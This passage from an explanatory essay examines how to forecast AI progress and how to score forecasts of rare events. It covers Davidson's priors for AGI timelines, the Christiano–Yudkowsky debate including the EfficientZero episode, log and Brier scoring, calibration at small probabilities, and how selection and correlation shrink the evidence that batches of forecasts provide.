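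Davidson attributes these problems to Laplace's rule leaving out the common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He compares using the rule to guessing that a building that has stood for a month will last about one more month, even though we already know that most buildings last far longer.

His remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, from knowledge of similar projects. If it is 1/N, then after *n* failed years his preferred version gives a chance of success in the next year of

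1 ÷ (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. With N = 300, the chance after 64 failures is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. The starting date now matters much less:

| Counting starts in | AGI by 2036, Laplace's rule | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 7% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 2000 | 43% | 4.8% |

A person who expected the work to take centuries learns little from the first 64 years of failure, so the exact number of years matters less. Even counting from 5000 BC still gives a probability of about 3%, if ancient years get less weight because technology advanced so slowly then.

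The remaining difficulty is choosing N. Davidson used four reference classes and thought the arguments from all of them were fairly weak. The most relevant class, in his view, was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes from the history of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for having picked successes, he suggested 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Technologies that transformed work and society, which are much rarer, suggested a limit of 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures, which had the best data but resemble AGI least, suggested about 1/170.

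Davidson used the remaining class as a consistency check. He supposed that scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them on average to arrive in ten years. To keep the total that low, the first-trial probability for each had to be below about 1/100. This limit quantifies a version of Karnofsky's worry about startups. In the end, Davidson favoured a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

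The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have both grown quickly, so the years to 2036 contain a large share of all the work ever done on AI. When Davidson defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. When he used computing power instead, it rose to 15%. He gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting these weights for the lack of AGI so far, he estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

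He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did. He deliberately excluded from both figures all evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Someone who has followed AI since 2021 has a great deal of this evidence, so for them 4.6% is a starting point rather than a forecast. The 4.6% includes both gradual and sudden arrivals of AGI. If sudden arrivals made up 30% of it, for example, the probability of a sudden arrival by 2036 would be about 1.4%.

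The method depends on judging that AGI is a respectable research goal, as most experts do. One objection is that the same method could assign a substantial probability to any wild event, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answered that the inputs for the stone would be very different, because people searched for it for centuries, no serious field is looking for it now, and it is probably impossible.

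A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which summarises the model, objected that research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson agrees that his series of trials is unrealistic. He argues that the inputs matter more than the story about trials, because a forecaster could assign the same probabilities directly to how long AGI will take. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, these agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two, because they made no assumption about how many steps were left.

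A forecaster who knows how many steps are left can get a very different result. Suppose AGI still needs three independent achievements, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Davidson considers full independence an aggressive assumption, since success with one part of a problem often makes the others easier.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

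A forecaster rarely knows the hazard rate, and this matters more over longer horizons. Sempere, for example, gave an ordinary technology a 10% chance of being the kind that jumps, with a 1% chance of a jump each year, and a 90% chance of never jumping. The average rate is 0.1% a year, but that isn't equivalent to a known, constant rate of 0.1%.

| Horizon | Known rate of 0.1% a year | 10% chance of a 1% rate, otherwise no jump |
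|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 500 years | 39% | 9.9% |

Over ten years the two probabilities are almost identical. Over 500 years they differ by a factor of four, because the second can never exceed 10%. Each year without a jump is also evidence that the technology is the kind that doesn't jump. After a century without one, the chance that it is the kind that jumps falls from 10% to about 4%, and the average rate falls with it.

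Davidson prefers an uncertain rate for the same reason. After 10,000 years of failed effort, a forecaster who assumed a known rate of 1/300 a year would still give AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the next year. In Davidson's model the chance would have fallen to 1/10,300. At the start, the known rate implies a 96% chance of success within 1,000 years, while his model implies only 77%.

Uncertainty about the rate lowers the long-run probability if the average rate stays the same, but it can raise the probability for someone who would otherwise have used a single best guess. Suppose rates of 0.02%, 0.2% and 2% a year seem equally plausible. The middle rate gives a ten-year probability of 2.0%. Using all three rates gives probabilities of 0.2%, 2.0% and 18.1%, which average 6.8%, and most of that comes from the highest rate. A forecaster unsure whether to use the "rarely" or "often" prior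 should therefore average the probabilities from each instead of picking a rate in the middle.

The weights in the average must also change as evidence arrives. In one of Davidson's examples, first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 begin with equal weight. If the weights stay fixed, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5%. But a first-trial probability of 1/10 would have made AGI likely long before 2020, so its weight should fall from a third to about 7%. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 5.4%.

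### Strange futures must share 100%

If a forecaster's list of possible futures covers every possibility and no two of those futures can both happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others.

Christiano used this constraint when Kosoy questioned how confident he was in gradual progress. He gave about 30% to a fast takeoff (a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it) and "maybe 10-20%" to Yudkowsky's more extreme world. He asked whether this was really high confidence, since he was spreading his probability over many strange futures and each got a similarly low probability. His examples were a future with no singularity (no runaway acceleration of technology), one in which output accelerates rapidly although machines do only a moderate share of mental work, and one in which a single world power stops economic growth before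 it becomes very fast.

At the middle of his range, these three futures and Yudkowsky's would have 15% each, or 60% in total. That leaves 40% for everything else, including the gradual takeoff that Christiano considers most likely. (The 60% leaves out the 30% for a fast takeoff, which may include some or all of Yudkowsky's future.) If Yudkowsky's future rises to 50% and the other three stay at 15%, only 5% remains. Christiano is therefore right that nobody can be very open to all of these futures and also give one of them a high probability.

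But the constraint allows a moderate increase, such as from 15% to the 25% that would not have puzzled Bensinger. That leaves 30% for everything outside the four. The extra ten points must come from other outcomes, but the constraint does not determine which ones. To show that they should not come from the gradual future, Christiano needs evidence that they are better assigned to it.

His argument also relies on the strange futures being separate and roughly equally plausible. They may overlap, since an AI seizing control of the world while the economy is still growing at its ordinary pace could count both as Yudkowsky's future and as a single power halting growth. Any overlap means the futures take up less than 60%, which leaves more room for the others.

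Equal treatment can't be a general rule either, because the result would depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. "No singularity" could be split into futures in which governments ban advanced AI, a war destroys the chip factories, or the technology stalls. Seven strange futures at 15% each already add up to 105%. Someone could make Yudkowsky's future look improbable just by listing more alternatives. To avoid this, a forecaster has to weigh the evidence for each future, which brings back the question of whether intelligence has a threshold.

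A larger change in probability requires more evidence. Going from 15% to 25% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, or slightly less than one bit, while going from 15% to 90% takes a ratio of 51, or almost six bits. A single suggestive precedent, such as the rise of humans over other species, could reasonably justify the first change. It is much harder to see how it could justify the second, since Christiano and Yudkowsky had both studied that precedent closely and still disagreed about what it implied.

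Christiano made the same demand about ordinary AI progress. He told Yudkowsky that pointing to isolated surprises would not win the argument, since Christiano might have given each one a 10% chance. He said Yudkowsky also had to explain how he could give such events more than 10% without giving too little probability to the uneventful results that Christiano expected the other 90% of the time.

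## How much evidence small-probability forecasts give

Christiano demands that anyone who claims credit for predicting a surprise also be marked down for the times they expected one and none came. Scoring rules do this by giving each forecast a score once the outcome is known. They also show how little we can learn from one outcome about two forecasters who both thought the event unlikely.

### Two scoring rules

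The logarithmic score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits to a 1952 proposal by Good, depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 50% scores −1, one who gave it 25% scores −2, and one who gave it 100% scores 0. A forecaster who gives an event an 8% chance gives 92% to its not happening, so they score log₂(0.92), or about −0.12, if it doesn't happen.

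Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's gives

log₂(p) − log₂(q) = log₂(p ÷ q)

where p and q are the probabilities the two gave to the actual outcome. Since p ÷ q is the likelihood ratio, a lead in log score is the evidence for one forecaster over the other, measured in bits. Leads from independent forecasts add up. As *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, a forecaster's total score is then the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes. A forecaster who is ten bits ahead gave that set about a thousand times the probability that their rival did.

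The Brier score uses the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Some authors double the score, which doesn't affect how forecasters rank.

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Some rules that sound reasonable are improper. Suppose a forecaster's score were the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believed an event had an 8% chance would expect to score 0.85 by forecasting 8%, but 0.92 by forecasting 0%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar fault in a score that seismologists had used to rank earthquake forecasts. Under that score, if the true chance is 0.1% and the reference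 forecast is 0.4%, a forecast of zero does best on average.

### Eight per cent against sixteen

Two forecasters might give an event probabilities of 8% and 16%, the figures behind Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet. If the event happens, the 16% forecaster gains log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit over the other. If it doesn't, the 8% forecaster gains log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits. The evidence therefore favours the higher forecast by 2 to 1 if the event happens, but favours the lower one by only about 1.1 to 1 if it doesn't.

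If 16% is the right probability, the higher forecaster's expected gain from each forecast is

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.050 bits

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log₂(20), or 4.32 bits, of evidence. Dividing 4.32 by the unrounded gain, 0.0498, gives about 87 independent forecasts. If 8% is right instead, the forecaster who gave the lower probability needs about 106 to reach the same odds. Both numbers assume the judge starts at even odds.

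Even 87 forecasts give 20 to 1 evidence only on average. If the true probability is 16%, the evidence after 87 forecasts favors the forecaster who said 16% by at least 20 to 1 about 54% of the time. Reaching that ratio takes at least 14 events. About 16% of the time, ten or fewer events occur, and the evidence favors the forecaster who wrongly said 8%.

Much smaller probabilities require many more forecasts. In each row below, the higher forecast is right and is twice the lower one.

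| Forecasts | Lower forecaster's gain if nothing happens | Higher forecaster's expected gain | Forecasts needed for 20 to 1 | Expected number of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 1.58 bits | 0.48 bits | 9 | 7 |
| 8% and 16% | 0.13 bits | 0.050 bits | 87 | 14 |
| 1% and 2% | 0.015 bits | 0.0056 bits | 765 | 15 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.0014 bits | 0.00056 bits | 7,745 | 15 |

The last column explains the pattern: when probabilities are small, a judge needs about 15 events to distinguish a forecast from one half as large, and rarer events take longer to reach that number. Even hundreds of forecasts give a judge little evidence if only two or three events have occurred.

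A wider disagreement takes fewer forecasts to settle. If one forecaster says 1%, the other says 10%, and 10% is right, about 21 are enough on average.

### A stricter standard

The Brier score can answer a slightly different question, which is whether a lead is too large to put down to luck. If 16% is right, the higher forecaster leads by an average of 0.08², or 0.0064, per forecast. The lead from a single forecast has a standard deviation of 0.0587, so after n forecasts the total lead has a standard error (its typical variation by chance) of 0.0587 × √n. The expected lead equals two standard errors when

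0.0064 × n = 2 × 0.0587 × √n

which gives n = 336. For 1% against 2% the same calculation gives 3,136.

The rise from 87 to 336 comes mostly from the stricter standard rather than the change of score. Even with the log score, the expected lead takes 278 forecasts to reach two standard errors. The two scores give similar results because both depend only on how many events happen when each forecaster gives the same probability every time. The 16% forecaster leads on the log score if more than 11.6% of the events happen, and on the Brier score if more than 12% do.

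Seismologists face the same problem with far smaller probabilities. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 places, each with the same chance of an earthquake, and compared a forecast of 0.1% with one of 0.033%. They calculated a confidence interval for the true rate and named a winner only if the whole interval favoured one forecast. When the true rate was 0.1%, they reached no verdict 70% of the time with the log score and 79% with the Brier score. When it was 0.033%, they reached no verdict about 85% of the time with either score. They hardly ever chose the wrong forecast.

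If ten earthquakes occur, as the 0.1% forecast predicts, the likelihood ratio favours 0.1% over 0.033% by about 75 to 1, but Serafini and colleagues' method is still inconclusive. The likelihood ratio compares only those two rates, while the method's confidence interval also allows for others. Ten earthquakes are still compatible with a rate of 0.05%, at which the 0.033% forecast would do better in the long run.

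Someone who is sure that one of two forecasters has the right number can therefore use the smaller sample sizes. Christiano and Yudkowsky gave rough figures that could both be wrong, so the larger sizes are a better guide to how much data we would need to tell which of them would do better on new questions.

### A batch of twenty

Most real batches (sets of forecasts scored together) are much smaller than this. Suppose a batch contains 20 possible jumps, and one forecaster gives each a 5% chance while another gives each 10%.

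| Events in 20 | Probability if the rate is 5% | Probability if the rate is 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 12% | 2.9 to 1 for 5% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 1.4 to 1 for 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 29% | 1.5 to 1 for 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 19% | 3.2 to 1 for 10% |
| 4 | 1% | 9% | 6.7 to 1 for 10% |

The chance that at most one of the 20 jumps happens is 74% if the true rate is 5% and 39% if it is 10%. That result looks like a clear success for the forecaster who gave the lower probability, but it favours them by less than 2 to 1.

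The strength of evidence this batch could give can be calculated before any outcome is known. No result could favour 5% over 10% by 20 to 1, because that would take 56 forecasts in a row without an event, and the batch has only 20. Six events would favour 10% by more than 20 to 1, but the chance of seeing six or more is only about 1% even if 10% is right.

### Quiet weeks and rare jumps

EfficientZero, the Atari-playing program, led Christiano and Yudkowsky to discuss how to keep score over time. On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view of current AI. He had at first expected the gain in efficiency to be tenfold or a hundredfold. The best available estimate was about fourfold, and two days later he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was no challenge to Christiano's view.

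In a later comment in his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano listed three things that had gone his way. The gain was probably close to earlier progress, DeepMind had similar results of its own, and DeepMind did not seem to have cared much about the measure. He said that he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of the three had been true, so the unsurprising outcome had to count somewhat in favor of his own. He is right, because if one outcome would lower someone's confidence in a view, consistent probabilities require the opposite outcome to raise it.

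Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", an informal unit of evidence with no fixed size. But he added that even jumpy progress has to look slow almost all the time. In a jumpy world, he wrote, "Paul wins soft steady Bayes points in most weeks", and Yudkowsky wins back more once every year or two.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the "rarely" forecaster gives a jump a 0.5% chance each week and the "often" forecaster gives it 1%. A week with a jump gives the "often" forecaster 1 bit. A quiet week gives the "rarely" forecaster

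log₂(0.995 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0073 bits

so it takes about 138 quiet weeks, or more than two and a half years, to offset one jump. The probabilities of such a long quiet spell confirm this. It has a 50% chance if the weekly rate is 0.5% and a 25% chance if the rate is 1%, which is a ratio of 2 to 1.

If 1% is right, jumps come every 100 weeks on average. The "often" forecaster loses about 0.72 bits between jumps and gains 1 bit at each jump, for a net gain of about 0.28 bits every two years. Yudkowsky could therefore score worse in almost every week and still finish ahead, as he described, but reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 30 years. If 0.5% is right, the "rarely" forecaster needs about 37 years to reach the same odds.

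The wait would be shorter if the forecasters disagreed more. If the "rarely" forecaster gave jumps a 0.1% chance each week instead of 0.5%, and the true chance were 1%, about four years would be enough. Following many trends at once would also shorten the wait, which is what Yudkowsky meant when he said that people should judge jerky progress by "a portfolio view over time". Thirty trends with independent outcomes would cut 30 years to about one.

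A quiet year is therefore weak evidence against the "often" prior, about 1.3 to 1 on these numbers. A jump is stronger evidence for it, but only 2 to 1, and the quiet weeks before and after the jump are evidence against the prior.

People who remember only the jumps leave out those quiet weeks, which creates a problem that meteorologists call the forecaster's dilemma. In a week with a jump, the higher forecast always scores better, whatever the true rate. Someone who says 50% every week would beat the 1% forecaster by 5.6 bits in each week with a jump and lose to them by almost 1 bit in every other week. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) quotes researchers who say that if an audience looks only at disasters that occurred, "always predicting a calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that restricting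 a proper score to extreme outcomes makes it improper.

This worry arises in practice. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) note that the public and the media pay special attention to extreme weather and judge a forecasting system's overall performance by it. Yudkowsky recognised something similar in his own haste over EfficientZero. He said he had not allowed for the "winner's curse of exciting news", the tendency of the most striking reports to look less impressive on closer inspection.

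### What a forecast of zero costs

If a forecaster who expects a long quiet spell rounds 0.1% down to 0%, their log score improves by 0.0014 bits each time nothing happens. If the event happens even once, the score is log₂(0), which is minus infinity, and no number of later successes can raise it. The likelihood ratio gives the same result, because it infinitely favors any forecast that gave the event some chance over one that gave it none.

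Very small forecasts are expensive too, but only by a finite amount. Suppose a rival gives 1% to an event that then happens:

| Forecast | Bits behind the 1% forecaster after the event |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 |
| 0.01% | 6.6 |
| 0.0001% | 13.3 |
| 0% | Infinite |

These differences barely change the Brier score. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.980 and a forecast of 0% gets 1.000. Partly for this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log scoring for forecasts of human extinction. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens can make up for it with other forecasts under the Brier score, but not under the log score, where the penalty is infinite.

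*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) argues against that score with an example from weather forecasting. An event has a true chance of 10%. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. Their average Brier penalties are 0.1000 and 0.1125, so the first forecaster scores better, despite ruling out an event that happens one time in ten. Jewson called that forecast a "disaster" and urged meteorologists to replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, which is the log score in another form.

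When the true chance is 10%, the Brier score favours a forecast of 0% over one of 25%, because it depends on absolute distance and 0% is ten points from the truth while 25% is fifteen. The log score gives more weight to ratios, but it doesn't always favour the higher forecast. In this case, its expected penalty for a forecast of 25% is about the same as for one of 2.3%.

Serafini and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on how people will use the forecasts. The log score may suit an alarm system, where false confidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may be adequate when overconfidence is less dangerous. They also note that a few unexpected events can dominate the total in scores based on likelihood. The log score is better for the dispute about jumps because the two sides disagree about ratios. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for anyone who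 cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

Another reason to avoid extreme forecasts, even when a strong argument supports one, is that the argument may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculation of the chance of a catastrophe holds only if the theory, model and arithmetic behind it are correct. Suppose an argument gives a one-in-a-million chance, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the true chance would be 1%. The overall probability is then about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the possible flaw. The paper's test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a real version of the machine in Kosoy's example.

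### Why calibration plots say little near zero

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To check it, people usually group forecasts by stated probability and plot the share of each group that came true against that probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points should lie near the diagonal, with about 30% of the 30% forecasts coming true.

Each point near zero rests on very few events. If a forecaster says 2% a hundred times and two of the events happen, the point lies on the diagonal, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 7%. The forecaster could therefore be overstating the chance by a factor of eight or understating it by a factor of three and a half. If the forecaster says 50% a hundred times and 50 of the events happen, the interval runs from 40% to 60%, which is wider in percentage points but much narrower as a ratio.

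A forecaster who wants the standard error to be a quarter of the true rate needs 16 forecasts at 50%, but 784 at 2%. The usual error bars, which assume a bell curve, would run from −0.7% to 4.7% for the 2% group, and a probability can't be negative. Serafini and colleagues therefore used exact intervals based on the binomial distribution.

The plot makes small errors harder to see. On an axis from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 1% when the truth is 3% is off by two hundredths of the plot's height, the same as a forecast of 50% when the truth is 52%. Under the log score, the average penalty for the first error is about 16 times the penalty for the second.

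Combining forecasts into a wider group gives more events but can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster says 1% on a hundred questions whose true chance is 4%, and 4% on another hundred whose true chance is 1%. In a group for forecasts from 0% to 5%, the average forecast and the expected share of events are both 2.5%. The plot would show excellent calibration, although the forecaster rated the riskier questions as less risky. Their expected log score would still be worse than if they had given the true chances, because the log score compares each forecast with its own outcome.

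### How well people judge small probabilities

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, helped study how much information forecasters lose when they replace precise probabilities with vaguer ones. In comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he reported that forecasters could distinguish fine shades of probability in almost every context the study examined. They gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, and he said that a difference such as that between 5% and 2% can matter for policy. So skilled people's forecasts can contain real information at that level. But when 5% is right, it takes about 184 independent forecasts to favor it over 2% by 20 to 1, so a study of many forecasts can detect skill that nobody could see in one person's short record.

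The evidence is much thinner for forecasts below 1%. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 paper by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who wrote that nobody had worked out how to design a tournament to test such forecasts, and doubted that anyone would have the patience, or live long enough, to run one. Their point is fair for a single rare event, such as a catastrophe that might come once in a thousand years, but less so for earthquakes or weather, where thousands of places can each supply an outcome.

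Small-probability forecasts are also unstable. According to Karger and colleagues, people tend to ignore a very small chance until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk to humanity differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

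If the event happens, a change that large shifts the log score by almost 20 bits, compared with one bit for the difference between 8% and 16%, and it has nothing to do with knowledge of AI. The graduates were not trained forecasters, so the effect is probably not the same size for people like Christiano. It might still go in the same direction, because anyone who spends months discussing one unlikely future has had their attention drawn to it.

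In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues suggest several remedies. Forecasters could practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where outcomes arrive quickly, and use diagrams to break an unlikely event into the steps that lead to it. Researchers could also check whether a person's forecasts are consistent. For example, someone who thinks a war is less likely in the next three years than in the next year has made an error, which researchers can detect without waiting to see whether a war happens. These checks can show that some small probabilities are wrong, but forecasts that pass them all can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

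Another proposal is to have forecasters predict one another's forecasts, which gives them a score within days. A tournament on threats to humanity tried this with superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-run questions) and experts on the threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting other people's answers put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

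This could mean that people who understand the opposing arguments end up with lower estimates, or that people with ordinary views are better at guessing what ordinary views are. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure only how well people know other forecasters' views.

The same tournament also tested whether argument could resolve disagreements that outcomes could not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither had materially changed the other's mind.

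## Selection, dependence and wording in real batches

A judge needs about 87 questions to tell a forecaster who says 8% from one who says 16%, assuming a fair sample of questions, independent outcomes and correct scoring. Real batches often violate all three assumptions. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the sampling problem in November 2021, when a striking result about Atari games seemed for a day or two to have settled their argument.

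### The EfficientZero episode

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues tested EfficientZero on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%. EfficientZero's mean score was 190.4% and its median was 116.0%. The researchers wrote that no program had beaten humans with so little data before, and that DQN, a program from 2015, had used 500 times as much to reach a similar level.

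EfficientZero builds on DeepMind's MuZero, which plans its moves with a model of the game that it learns as it plays. MuZero learns this model only from rewards and from its own estimates of good moves and positions. EfficientZero also compares its predicted game state with the actual next one, so each step gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of a few.

When Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero's results falsified Christiano's view, he believed that DeepMind had put substantial effort into this kind of program and that a university team now seemed to have far surpassed DeepMind. He noted that EfficientZero had used 100,000 frames of play and MuZero 200 million, 2,000 times as many, but warned that MuZero had apparently reached a higher level of play.

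The paper reported that EfficientZero's mean score was 170% higher than the previous best, or 2.7 times as high. Yudkowsky thought this ratio meant little. He wanted to know how much more play the older program would have needed to catch up, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure.

Nobody had run that experiment. The best available figure came from the writer gwern (2021), in *EfficientZero*, an online discussion of the paper. On gwern's reading of a chart, EfficientZero reached about 190% of the human score, while the version of MuZero it was built on reached about 50% with the same amount of play. If scores rise in proportion to play, the older program would need

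190 ÷ 50 = 3.8

times as much. The proportionality is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the older program's score rose only with the square root of play, it would need 3.8², or about 14 times as much. Shah noted that Atari scores often level off, which would push the figure up further. Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author, who replied that the team had not measured this because the runs were too expensive.

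MuZero was also the wrong baseline, because it had never held the record on this benchmark. The previous record came from a small academic group in 2020. Christiano guessed that efficiency had risen fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold in the latest. If he was right, efficiency rose about 3.2-fold a year on average, and the latest gain was only slightly larger than usual.

Holden Karnofsky then asked why the argument was still going. He had assumed Yudkowsky was talking about a gain of at least tenfold, and expected him to withdraw the claim once the estimate fell to fourfold and nobody disputed Christiano's account of earlier progress. He asked whether Yudkowsky had meant all along that a fourfold gain would refute Christiano. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his own fault, and that fourfold over two years was the standard speed of software improvement.

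Benchmark gains are also a poor test of his view, as his answer to Karnofsky showed. He thought disaster was more likely to begin when a new idea made something previously impossible work, given enough computing power. In a story he was drafting about the end of the world, the decisive paper looked like a 20% improvement, so a list of the year's biggest benchmark gains would leave it out.

Within days, DeepMind published similar work, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021). It added the same kind of extra prediction to MuZero, which improved both scores and data efficiency. Christiano took this as a sign that the university team had not pulled ahead. The comparison is indirect, since DeepMind used Atari-like games with changing levels and a simulated robot arm instead of the Atari games. Beth Barnes, another participant,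 heard from a friend at DeepMind that people there had tried the idea before they were focused on data efficiency and had found that it didn't help.

Three weeks later Christiano claimed some credit for this, and Yudkowsky conceded the "Bayes point". Yudkowsky's model of the technology had allowed for a leap, Christiano's had implied there shouldn't be one, and it looked as though there mostly hadn't been. Christiano agreed that the size of the gain was still unknown and that the episode shouldn't change anyone's views much.

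EfficientZero was nevertheless a real advance. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, still held the benchmark record according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). But most work on the benchmark is more like *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026). They combined five copies of an existing program and raised its typical score from 0.84 to 0.96 of the human level, using about eight times as much computation. People debating sudden progress are unlikely to mention a 14% gain like this one.

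### What a striking example is worth

Suppose that researchers follow 100 benchmarks. One forecaster gives each a 5% chance of a jump this year, and another gives each 10%. If a judge picks one benchmark in January and it jumps, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 2 to 1. Suppose instead that the judge picks nothing and in December hears that some benchmark has jumped. The relevant probabilities are now those of at least one jump among the hundred:

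1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

1 − 0.90^100 ≈ 99.997%

The ratio is 1.006 to 1, which is practically no evidence, because both forecasters expected some benchmark to jump. They disagree only about how many would, with one expecting five and the other ten, so a full count could distinguish between them but a single report can't.

Two weeks before EfficientZero, Yudkowsky posted a link that struck him as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano, so he was not looking only for results that helped his own case. Picking results because they are interesting is fairer than picking them because they suit one side, but it still leaves out the dull ones.

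The most striking results also tend to be overestimates. Suppose 20 teams make improvements of the same true size, and chance typically pushes a measurement up or down by a factor of 1.5. The best-looking of the 20 results will then overstate its gain about twofold. Atari scores are noisy enough for this to matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) describes a test in which researchers trained each of several programs 100 times on the Atari 100k games. They found that comparing median scores took about 50 to 100 runs, which is too many for most projects. Many in the field had believed that 20 or 30 were enough.

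Christiano's demand that a rival also answer for the uneventful 90% puts the dull cases back into the count. Take 20 possible surprises, and suppose that Christiano gives each 10% and a rival gives each 30%. Two of them happen. Each favours the rival by 3 to 1, so someone who hears only about these two will think the rival is ahead by 9 to 1. But each of the 18 quiet outcomes favours Christiano by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29 to 1. Over the whole batch the likelihood ratio is

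3² × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)^18 ≈ 0.098

which is about 10 to 1 in Christiano's favour. The rival comes out ahead only if at least four of the 20 surprises happen.

### One cause behind many outcomes

A complete list of questions, fixed in advance, can still contain much less evidence than its length suggests. If AI improves unusually fast for a year, forecasts about mathematics, programming, company revenue and chip sales may all come true together. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

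design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the average correlation between pairs of outcomes. The design effect is the factor by which these correlations raise the variance of the number of events. That variance is the sum of the n separate variances when outcomes are independent, and correlation adds a term for every pair.

Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent forecasts that would be about as informative. For 100 forecasts with a correlation of 0.1,

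100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 100 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 9

Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps:

| Correlation | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However many questions a judge uses, they count as at most 1 ÷ r independent ones, where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.1 that is ten, so the judge could never reach the 87 needed to separate 8% from 16%. The same correlation would also slow down Yudkowsky's portfolio of trends. Thirty trends would count as fewer than eight independent ones, so they would cut the 30-year wait for decisive evidence to about four years, rather than the one year it would take if the trends were independent.

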